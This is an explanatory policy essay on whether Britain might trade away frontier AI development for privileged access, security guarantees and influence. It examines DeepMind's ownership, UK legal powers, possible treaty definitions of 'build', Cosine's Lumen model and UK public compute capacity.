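# Would the United Kingdom Give Up Frontier AI for Privileged Access and Influence?

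## What would Britain be asked to give up?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the ability to train them. Developers make a model by training it, which means running vast amounts of data through specialised chips in large data centres. The chips and data centres are together called compute. A model that led the field two years ago is ordinary now, so a promise about frontier AI applies to whichever models are most capable while the promise is in force.

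Few companies work at that level. OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Google DeepMind began in London as an independent company and is still based there, but Google owns it.

Under some proposed international agreements, most states would agree not to build frontier AI models in exchange for access to the models that others build, protection, money, or a say in the rules. The United Kingdom is an awkward case because it is a middle power, with real technical and diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China. It has more to lose by signing than most countries do, but less chance than either of them of going its own way.

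### Not having it, not wanting it, promising not to build it

"Non-frontier status" covers three situations that are easy to run together.

Most countries lack frontier AI, but not necessarily because they decided to give it up. The United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI*, and most states will never be able to build or sustain frontier infrastructure alone.

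A country might also have some of the means to build frontier AI but choose to use them elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute describes a choice between competing to train the most advanced models and using existing AI across the economy. A government that chooses the second can change course at the next budget, limited only by money, skills and time.

Britain would be asked to promise other states that it would not build frontier AI. A later government that changed its mind would have to break the agreement or withdraw from it, and would risk losing whatever Britain had received for signing. Other states would want proof of compliance, which probably means inspectors. The promise would also have to cover private companies, because if a firm in Britain trained the world's best model, the government would at best be complying only technically. This is a serious matter for Britain because Google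 DeepMind is based in London.

A country that promises not to develop frontier AI gives up option value, which is the value of keeping the right to develop it later, even if it would not do so now. Any compensation would be for giving up that option, not for lacking frontier AI already. The option is worth almost nothing to a small, poor state, so it loses little by signing and the other side needs to offer little in return. A richer state without a leading laboratory still has something to give up, because it could host another country's project or help fund a joint one.

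If ownership is the test, Britain lacks frontier AI. In March 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that there was no British large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) and that the major AI companies all had their headquarters abroad, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). But Britain had not chosen to go without frontier AI. On 8 July Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named frontier models, chips and compute as layers in which she would like Britain to have sovereign capability, as Onwurah told the Commons the next day (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). Stating this aim does not fund it, and Kendall left the post later that month.

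### The shape of the bargain

Britain would be asked to accept a limit on training AI models. This could be a cap on the compute used to train any one model, or a ban on models that pass some capability test; published proposals differ. In return, Britain could get privileged access to another country's frontier models, meaning earlier, deeper or more dependable use than other states get. For security, it might get help defending against attacks that use AI, or a guarantee that the builders of frontier models will not turn their advantage on Britain. It could also get a share of the profits and a seat, perhaps with a vote, in whatever body oversees the builders.

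Britain would be bound by the limit from the first day, while the benefits would arrive over years and depend on those building frontier AI continuing to deliver them. Engineers who cannot train frontier models at home will go where they can, so a country that chooses not to build them for ten years may end up unable to. Access is the most vulnerable of the benefits, as Britain learned in 2026 when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models.

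The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the familiar example of such an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with weapons undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Britain kept its weapons because the treaty classes states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Under an AI agreement on the same pattern, Britain could well be one of the states that gives up the technology.

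As of early December 2026, no government has publicly offered Britain such a deal. A private approach is possible, but there is no public sign of one, and the public positions of the two governments that matter most suggest they favour a different course.

Washington is offering to export AI technology to its allies. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation presented a plan to equip them with "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as telling the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A government that holds this view is unlikely to sponsor a treaty on who may train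 which AI models, though it might still strike a private deal with one ally.

London has a proposal of its own, and it is a different thing again. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

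- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All four concern how developers behave. None would require a state to give up frontier AI.

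The bargain is still worth working out, because the worry behind it is now official. Burnham was acting on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute, while "highly uncertain", believes AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them on the current course. Governments that came to share that belief might well conclude that fewer developers would be easier to monitor. Any treaty on forgoing frontier AI would also need independent checking, the third guardrail.

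An offer would have to improve on what Britain already gets without promising anything in return. Britain has partnerships with several large technology companies. In a policy brief, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, classes these as access agreements that do little to build British capacity, and warns of "managed dependence". That is a fair complaint. If Britain is drifting into dependence anyway, it might as well accept a bargain that compensates it. But ordinary contracts leave it free to change course.

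### Which part of AI?

AI has four layers, and a state can give up one and keep the rest. The first is chips, and the second is the data centres that house, power and cool them. The third is models, and the fourth is applications, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes. A promise not to train frontier models applies to the third layer. Britain could still design chips, host data centres, train smaller models and write software for hospitals. Unless the terms forbade it, Britain could also run open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can use them and no supplier can withdraw them.

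The layers are harder to separate in practice. A data centre that can run models for millions of users can often train one too, so inspectors checking a promise about models would want to look inside data centres. Britain would also gain less from the right to keep a layer that foreign firms already dominate. Onwurah told the March debate, citing the competition regulator, that Amazon Web Services had 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent.

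Much of the confusion on this subject comes from politicians applying the word "sovereign" to different layers of technology. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested in the same debate that sovereign technology is technology a foreign power could not switch off. Onwurah also read out a Commons Library definition about an organisation's capacity to make "intelligent, informed choices", and pointed out that by that definition, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty. The White House applies the word to technology that America exports. Wrigley's test is the useful one for judging a bargain, because the danger in relying on someone else's frontier model is that they may turn it off.

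*Global Britain in a competitive age*, the UK government's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy, introduced a framework for these choices called "own, collaborate, access". To own a technology is to lead in it and hold it at home, from discovery through to large-scale manufacture and sale. To collaborate is to contribute something unique to work with others. To access a technology is to acquire it from elsewhere, "through options, deals and relationships". The review adds that owning will always involve some collaboration and access. This is true of AI, since a British frontier model would still run on imported chips.

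The Institute for Manufacturing's *Own-collaborate-access framework*, a guide from Cambridge, lists what a government should consider when deciding whether to own a technology, collaborate on it or secure access to it: how much control the country needs for its supply chains, economy and defence, what it could realistically develop from its current position, and what the result would be worth, including the benefits to neighbouring industries. For frontier models, the first two considerations conflict. The need for control favours ownership, but Britain has so little of the world's compute that its realistic prospects favour access.

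In these terms, forgoing frontier AI would mean giving up the "own" option for one layer and making that decision binding by treaty. Under the 2021 framework, a minister who has settled for access can reconsider when circumstances change, but a treaty would remove that freedom. Whether Britain could still "collaborate" would depend on the treaty's wording. It might ban national projects but allow a joint one, which Britain could join if it had something unique to contribute. Discussions that focus on access can easily overlook that Britain would have fewer such contributions to offer once it stopped training frontier models.

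The framework has had little practical force lately. A Conservative government wrote it, and the Labour government that followed had not referred to it in any publication, according to a report by Onwurah's committee covered in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Onwurah called the framework a useful foundation that ministers apply at too high a level to guide decisions. The committee wanted the government to say which capabilities it meant to secure. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies needing British investment because he said it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The MPs replied that Russia and China would learn little from a list and that it was British companies that lacked the information. The MPs' argument seems stronger. A government that has not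 settled what it needs to own will also struggle to judge what it would lose by giving any of it up for privileged access and influence.

### Who would decide?

Burnham, formerly mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister in July 2026. His first priorities were the cost of living, power for the regions and social care. Ball (2026) observed in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that few of these seemed to involve technology. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

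His minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, is the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

Until July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handled most of this. Rishi Sunak's government created the department in 2023 to drive growth and make Britain a science and technology superpower, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* recounts, and Labour moved the government's main digital services into it the following year. Burnham abolished it in his first days. He moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive the overall strategy, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government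 changes*. In September, a ministerial letter set out a fuller division of responsibilities, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, a former science minister |
| AISI, and the use of AI in the civil service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
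| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds |
| Cyber security, digital skills, oversight of the tech sector | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under Lisa Nandy |
| AI Economics Institute | Prime minister's office and the Treasury, jointly |

So no single department holds AI policy. The prime minister has strategy and safety, and the business department has the money and the data centres. Narayan serves in both. Koopman found that ministers still had a "small number of policy areas" to allocate nearly two months after the abolition.

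If an offer came, a limit on training would fall hardest on the business department, which is responsible for attracting investment in AI, while better access for AISI's testers would benefit the prime minister's office. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and an argument between the two would presumably go there.

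## Does Britain have frontier AI of its own to give up?

Google DeepMind is the closest thing Britain has to a frontier AI developer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The founders asked Google for an ethics board and a ban on military use, but the British government made no public demands. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm, a chip designer in Cambridge, two years later, it gave undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Britain and double its British workforce. The takeover rules that made those undertakings binding applied to Arm because it was a listed company, but they did not cover a private start-up like DeepMind.

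Google has since tightened its control of DeepMind. The founders spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI team. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run the laboratory and oversee Gemini, Google's main family of models. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reported that he had moved to California during the previous year and that oversight of Gemini had moved with him.

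Google disputes that London has lost out. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. But Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some staff regard the changes as a further loss of independence. Both accounts could be true, because London can do a great deal of research while someone in California decides what the next Gemini will be. According to press reports summarised in Parekh's *'Plot Twists' in Global AI*, Hassabis is staying in London, along with AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) and the rest of the science work. That is valuable to Britain, but a promise about frontier models would mostly not cover it.

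Google does not publish a figure for DeepMind's London staff. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that DeepMind has roughly 1,000 to 2,000 staff in Britain, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates 4,013 worldwide in March 2026. If both are about right, between a quarter and a half of DeepMind's staff work in Britain. FutureSearch expects the British workforce to grow modestly by 2027, but gives a 25 to 30 per cent chance that it will shrink.

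Rivals are hiring some of DeepMind's best people. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. DeepMind still hires more researchers and engineers than it loses, but the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). These figures are global, and the ratio for London alone may differ.

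### What the British company owns

DeepMind's legal home is a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, but its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a contractor to Alphabet rather than a national asset. The company took in £1,325 million that year, all of it from other Alphabet companies paying for research and development. Alphabet owns its only issued share through a British holding company. Hassabis was not a director. The workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", which charge DeepMind for its use.

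The company's accounts list almost no equipment that could train a model. Its physical assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fittings, and it had written its computer equipment down to nothing. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in the year, including heating, which a 100-megawatt data centre would use in about three days. Google DeepMind says its models are trained on Google's infrastructure, using chips that Google designs, but does not say in which country. Most of Google's data centres are in the United States, so most of the training probably happens there.

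The accounts also don't settle who owns the weights, which are a model's trained parameters. DeepMind records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so the weights would not appear among its assets even if it owned them. The way Alphabet pays DeepMind is better evidence. DeepMind charges for its services at a margin above its costs, and in 2024 its income was about 19 per cent higher than its administrative costs. A company that owned Gemini would more likely earn royalties or sales revenue. The payments therefore suggest that the customer, some other part of Alphabet, owns what DeepMind makes, though only the contracts between them could prove it.

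Britain does get tax and wages from DeepMind. The company's corporation tax charge for 2024 was £57 million, about half of it deferred tax from using up past losses. It spent £1,012 million on staff and related costs. That is about £506,000 for each of its estimated 2,000 staff, so either DeepMind spends a very large amount per person or the headcount estimate is too low. Income tax and National Insurance on a pay bill near that size would probably raise several hundred million pounds a year.

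### What could the government make Google do?

Ministers' most useful power comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They can examine a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset and, if they find a risk to national security, block it, attach conditions or unwind it. AI is one of the sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking a large stake in a company. If Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind to a foreign investor, ministers could use the Act to stop the sale. But the Act covers only deals from November 2020 onwards, so they cannot use it to review DeepMind's 2014 sale. The reshuffle of August 2026 did not change ownership, so there was no deal for ministers to examine.

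The Act's power over assets is more promising. It covers source code, algorithms and software, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It can also apply to transfers within a corporate group, so ministers could in principle examine a transfer of weights from DeepMind to its American parent. That would help only if DeepMind held the weights, and it could at most keep an existing model in Britain, because ministers could not use the Act to make Google train the next one here.

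Export controls have a similar limit. Under the Export Control Act 2002, the government can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, including by email. The British lists have covered things like advanced chip-making and quantum computers, but not the weights of general-purpose AI models as such. If ministers added them, they would have to control transfers between London and California inside a single company, and if Google keeps the weights on servers in America, there would be no export to stop. A researcher who moves to California also takes a good deal of knowledge that licensing officers cannot inspect.

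Employment law protects people who work in Britain whichever Alphabet company employs them. An employer planning to cut 100 or more jobs at one establishment must first consult for at least 45 days, but can then go ahead. About 300 of DeepMind's London employees have backed a drive to unionise over military AI contracts, according to FutureSearch. If they won recognition through the statutory procedure, Google would have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over military contracts or where it trains Gemini.

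Company law gives the government the least power over DeepMind. The company must file accounts, and its directors must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholder, Alphabet. The state holds no special share with a veto. Parliament could nationalise the company, but the researchers would still work for Google. In return for paying compensation, the state would get some furniture, £459 million in debts owed by other Alphabet companies, and about £212 million in tax refunds owed by the state.

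So existing law would let Britain obstruct Google at a few points but not direct the work. Parliament could more easily ban the work by making it an offence to train a frontier model in Britain without a licence, and a treaty would probably require something similar. Britain could therefore stop DeepMind's frontier work in London, but could not keep it there if Google chose to move it.

The government got its recent benefits from DeepMind by asking for them, without giving up any right to build AI in return. In December 2025 the two announced a partnership that gives British scientists priority access to some of DeepMind's AI tools, City AM reported. DeepMind also said it would open an automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

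### The other laboratories, and the universities

DeepMind's American competitors have come to London to hire from it. OpenAI opened an office there in 2023, its first outside the United States, and is expanding its research hub. Anthropic is taking space for 800 people. FutureSearch reports both details and links the growth to aggressive poaching of DeepMind staff. The Anthropic figure counts desks, and the number of staff there now is probably much lower. Microsoft set up a London AI hub in 2024 under Jordan Hoffmann, a former DeepMind researcher. *Cohere triples its London base* (Young, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer is expanding its office in the hope of selling to British buyers who want sovereign AI.

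If all this growth happens, Britain's frontier workforce will depend less on Google's plans. London would have several frontier employers, so researchers who lost a job at one could find work at another. This would be better for the government than relying on Google alone, but the employers would still be foreign-owned, any of them could move a team abroad, and British ministers would have no more say over what the researchers build.

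Universities supply many of Britain's AI researchers. Hassabis took his doctorate at University College London, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, was a professor there. In 2019 the government funded 16 centres to train about 1,000 doctoral students in AI over several years, and in 2023 it put £117 million into a further 12. Going by the first scheme's figures, this funding produces perhaps 200 new doctorates a year, on top of students with other funding. That is a respectable number for a middle power, but a handful of expanding laboratories could hire all of these graduates.

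Where AI doctoral graduates go afterwards is harder to establish. The official Graduate Outcomes survey asks people what they are doing fifteen months after they finish, but its published tables do not show which laboratories AI doctoral graduates join. The big employers' growth shows that they attract staff. They give universities little money in return. DeepMind gave £3.9 million in academic donations and sponsorship in 2024, down from £14.4 million the year before, compared with staff costs of £1 billion. A British promise not to build frontier models could remove the local jobs that persuade many students, and some of their teachers, to stay in the country, though it would not close any university department.

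### Would work done in London for an American company count?

Suppose Britain has signed a treaty promising not to build frontier AI. A team in London then designs a better way to train models and sends it to colleagues in California, who use it in the next Gemini. Whether Britain has broken its promise depends on what the treaty means by "build", and there are at least three plausible tests.

| Test | What Britain would have to stop | Jobs and tax | Talent |
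|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Frontier training by British-owned developers | Very little now | Ambitious founders leave or sell to foreigners |
| Location | Frontier training runs in British data centres | Few research jobs; some future investment in data centres | Little change at first |
| Research | Work in Britain that contributes to a frontier model trained anywhere | Many of DeepMind's 1,000 to 2,000 jobs, others at its rivals, and perhaps hundreds of millions of pounds a year in tax | Researchers move to wherever the work is legal |

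An ownership test would favour foreign laboratories. DeepMind would count as American and could continue its work, while the whole burden would fall on British firms trying to compete with it. A founder in London who wanted to train a frontier model would first have to sell the company to an American one, as DeepMind's founders did in 2014. Other signatories might also object, because any country could keep its promise while hosting a foreign-owned frontier project.

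Location is much easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors know what to look for. Britain could probably accept this test. If Google already trains its models elsewhere, a ban on training in Britain would have little effect on DeepMind's London staff. Later, though, the ban could deter investors from building data centres, and it would prevent Britain from training a national model at home.

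The research test is the most worrying for Britain. It best fits the purpose of a treaty meant to reduce the number of places that advance the frontier, since a good idea from London may advance it more than a large data centre. But the test is very hard to define. Much safety research involves experiments on frontier models, and some of it makes them more useful. A university paper on faster training helps every developer who reads it. Inspectors would need to look at code, internal messages and remote connections to foreign data centres, and researchers could avoid inspection by moving to California or Zurich. A treaty could also cover British researchers abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its ban to its own citizens in other countries, and a similar clause here would bar British citizens from frontier research at any laboratory in the world.

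The test Britain faced would depend on who else was signing. An American government offering privileged access to an ally would have no reason to shut down American companies' London offices, so it would favour a test based on ownership or location. China might regard the same offices as a branch of an American frontier programme in a country that had promised not to have one. A deal that included both powers would therefore put more British jobs at risk than a deal with the United States alone. Either way, Britain would need the treaty to define "build" before it signed, because every later dispute over an undefined term would put a thousand or more London jobs at stake.

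### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, a London start-up about three years old, is making the most prominent British-owned attempt at a frontier model. It is building Lumen Sovereign, a family of models that customers could run on their own machines without an internet connection. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme is backing it. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* lists BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems among the members of a coalition that will help shape the models, and Vodafone's business arm joined in July.

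These companies have not committed to much. Each signed a memorandum of understanding to help shape the model, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026), but such a memorandum is normally a statement of intent and commits nobody to buy anything. The memoranda do show that large British companies worry about relying on American suppliers, which is useful evidence of demand. They don't show whether those companies would pay for a weaker model to avoid that risk.

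As of early December 2026 Cosine has not released Lumen, so nobody can test it against the leading models. The schedule has slipped a little. In June the plan was to deploy it in 2026, and in July Cosine (2026) was aiming to finish by the end of the year. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* now offers two versions, with one trillion and 200 billion parameters, from the first quarter of 2027. Delays of a few months are ordinary in the industry, and Google has missed dates too, but the leading models will have improved by then.

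The computing power is a better guide to what Lumen can be. Startups Magazine reported that the government awarded Cosine 500,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 such chips, so the award equals less than four days of the whole machine. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for using relatively little computing power, reported using about 2.8 million hours on broadly similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024. Cosine may have other computing power, and methods have improved since then, but less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used for a model now two years old is not enough to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic.

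Cosine calls Lumen "the UK's first frontier LLM", but also describes it as specialising in British and European regulation, old programming languages and critical operations. A specialist model of that kind is not frontier AI, though a bank with millions of lines of ageing code might find it more useful than a more capable general model it is not allowed to use.

A treaty might well allow Lumen. Even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak, 500,000 chip-hours would yield roughly 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵, and a cap meant to catch frontier models in 2026 would surely be higher. Britain could promise not to build frontier AI and still let Cosine carry on, but it would give up the chance to build Lumen's much larger successors.

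The cost of training can keep British founders from building frontier models even without a treaty. In Kao Data's *Can the UK Produce a Frontier AI Company?*, Jennifer Umoke, who founded the London company Brilliant AI, says she wanted to train frontier models from the start but found the funding requirements "astronomical" and built products on OpenAI's models instead. She calls this being an "AI taker" rather than an "AI maker". Kao Data runs data centres and would benefit from more AI training in Britain. Her account is still plausible, but it doesn't show how many other founders gave up for the same reason.

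### Did DeepMind hold back British rivals?

Ross Taylor, a British researcher who co-founded the website Papers with Code and later worked on language models at Meta, argues that Britain held back its own AI companies by treating DeepMind as a national champion. This is plausible, because ministers who wanted a British success story in AI already had one and so had less reason to look for another. Start-ups also had to compete with Google's salaries to hire staff. A government that counts an American company's subsidiary as British may not notice that it lacks a frontier company of its own until the parent company moves the important decisions elsewhere, as Google did in August.

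The usual reply is that without DeepMind, British rivals would have had far fewer people to hire. DeepMind gave researchers a reason to stay in London or move there when hardly anyone else in the country would pay for that kind of work. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had less reason to open large offices in the city. Some DeepMind people have now started their own companies. Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* lists the company among the first recipients of the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

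The reply does not fully answer Taylor, because DeepMind could have trained a generation of researchers and also made it harder for British employers to hire them. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing what would have happened if the 2014 sale had not gone ahead. An independent DeepMind might have become a British OpenAI, or it might have run out of money, since Google paid for the computing power behind its best-known work.

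A government weighing an offer would find it hard to judge when to accept. If Taylor is right, Google's retreat to California may soon help British companies, because experienced people in London will be looking for other work and ministers can no longer pretend that DeepMind is British. The right to build frontier AI would then be worth more to Britain in the next few years than it was in the last ten. If the reply is right and the talent depended on DeepMind all along, that right will lose value as the laboratory's centre moves away, and Britain would do better to trade it early. Ineffable Intelligence is an early test of which view is right. An ownership rule would bind the company from the day Britain signed but would not affect Google's researchers in London.

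## Could Britain assemble enough computing power for a frontier model?

A British developer with the right researchers would still need somewhere to train its models. The strongest public machine for this is the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, where Cosine has its allocation. It has 5,448 NVIDIA chips and draws just under 5 megawatts (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). Britain's earlier machines of this type had a few hundred older chips each. Isambard-AI cost over £200 million to build, or over £300 million including five or six years of running costs.

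Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that the government funds for universities, companies and public bodies. The other founding machine was Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel chips. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with roughly six times Dawn's performance (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*).

The AIRR has done well at what the government built it for. Researchers at 43 universities have used it for 414 projects, according to an official evaluation described in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). But demand is now close to capacity, and a frontier training run would push all those users off Isambard-AI for months. The machine also fell within a year from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, because other countries built bigger ones.

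The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public compute by 2030, including more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. Some of the money will replace old machines, and Isambard-AI itself will be near the end of its planned life by 2030.

Two of the planned machines each cost £750 million and are often confused. One is the Next National Supercomputer in Edinburgh. Its price covers building and running it, including contingency, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). EPCC, an Edinburgh centre, will run it mostly for scientific modelling such as climate forecasts. The government first planned to open it in 2027, but EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) gives early 2028. The other machine is an AI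 supercomputer for the AIRR, due in 2030.

### Counting the £1.1 billion once

The AIRR supercomputer makes up about two-thirds of the AI Hardware Plan, which the government published in June 2026. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists these sums:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI supercomputer for the AIRR, including £400 million for specialised chips | £750 million |
| British Business Bank money for a fund investing in hardware companies | up to £150 million |
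| Research and testing of new AI hardware | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |
| Total | about £1.12 billion |

The £750 million already includes the £400 million for chips. Edinburgh is outside the plan, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, but the AIRR machine probably draws on the £1 billion or more that ministers had already promised the AIRR in 2025.

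The £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" that the trade press reported in September is almost certainly the same money as the Hardware Plan from June. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* gives the same total and the same £750 million for a supercomputer and chips. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), from 8 December, still put the Hardware Plan at £1.1 billion, so it seems the government had not added a second billion by then.

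The first large chip order went to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Their contracts are worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Ministers had planned to award the contracts in the summer but announced them in December. The money comes from a scheme to buy inference chips, which run trained models. These chips will do little to help Britain train a frontier model, but they would be very useful to a country that had promised not to train one and wanted to run other people's models on its own machines.

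### How long would one model take?

Isambard-AI's advertised speed is 21 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, imprecise kind that suits AI. About half of that speed depends on a chip feature that skips zeros in the data, which ordinary training can rarely use. The speed of the H100, the NVIDIA processor inside each of Isambard-AI's chips, is a better starting point. The AI Chip Users Documentation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists that speed as 1,979 trillion calculations a second.

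Even that figure is a theoretical maximum, which chips don't reach in practice because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. This estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of it, which is probably generous.

5,448 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds = 3.7 × 10²³ calculations a day

Developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models took, so figures for what a frontier model needs are mostly outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The least certain figures come from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model in 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ for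 2028.

| Model | Calculations | All of Isambard-AI | The whole AIRR in 2030, at 20 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 43 days | 2 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 years | 67 days |
| Leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9.6 years | 6 months |
| Leading model of 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 147 years | 7.4 years |

If the chips ran at only 20 per cent of their maximum, all these times would double. Nobody would start a ten-year run, since the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical limit. In a year, Isambard-AI could do about a tenth of the computation used to train a leading model of 2026.

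The real times for 2030 would be longer than the table suggests, because the AIRR will be a collection of separate machines and rented cloud services, and some of its chips will suit inference better than training. Twentyfold growth in five years is also about 1.8 times a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020.

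If everything goes to plan, the British state's AIRR will have the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s in 2030, roughly what OpenAI was using seven years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

If Britain signed a treaty capping any single training run at 10²⁶ calculations, it would give up little of what its public machines can do now, because Isambard-AI would need about nine months of uninterrupted work to reach the cap. The AIRR of 2030 could reach it in two weeks, so the treaty would more tightly limit the use of computing power that Britain has already decided to pay for.

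### Could Britain just pay for it?

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion (£37 billion at 75p to the dollar) on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would spend the British government's entire £2 billion, meant to last until 2030, in less than three weeks. Anthropic is not far behind, having spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

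This comparison is a little unfair, because a laboratory's bill includes the cost of serving its customers. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers and half for research, including training. If that split still holds, its research compute costs nearly £19 billion a year, compared with a British average of about £400 million. Matching it would take roughly as much as the government spends on all research and development.

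To finish a single training run for a leading 2026 model in 100 days, Britain would need about 190,000 H100s, on the same assumptions as before, or the equivalent of 35 Isambard-AIs. Building them at the price of the first would cost £7 billion, though newer chips provide more computing power for the money. Renting would be much cheaper. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour per H100, the run would cost between £700 million and £1 billion, though rental prices change a lot.

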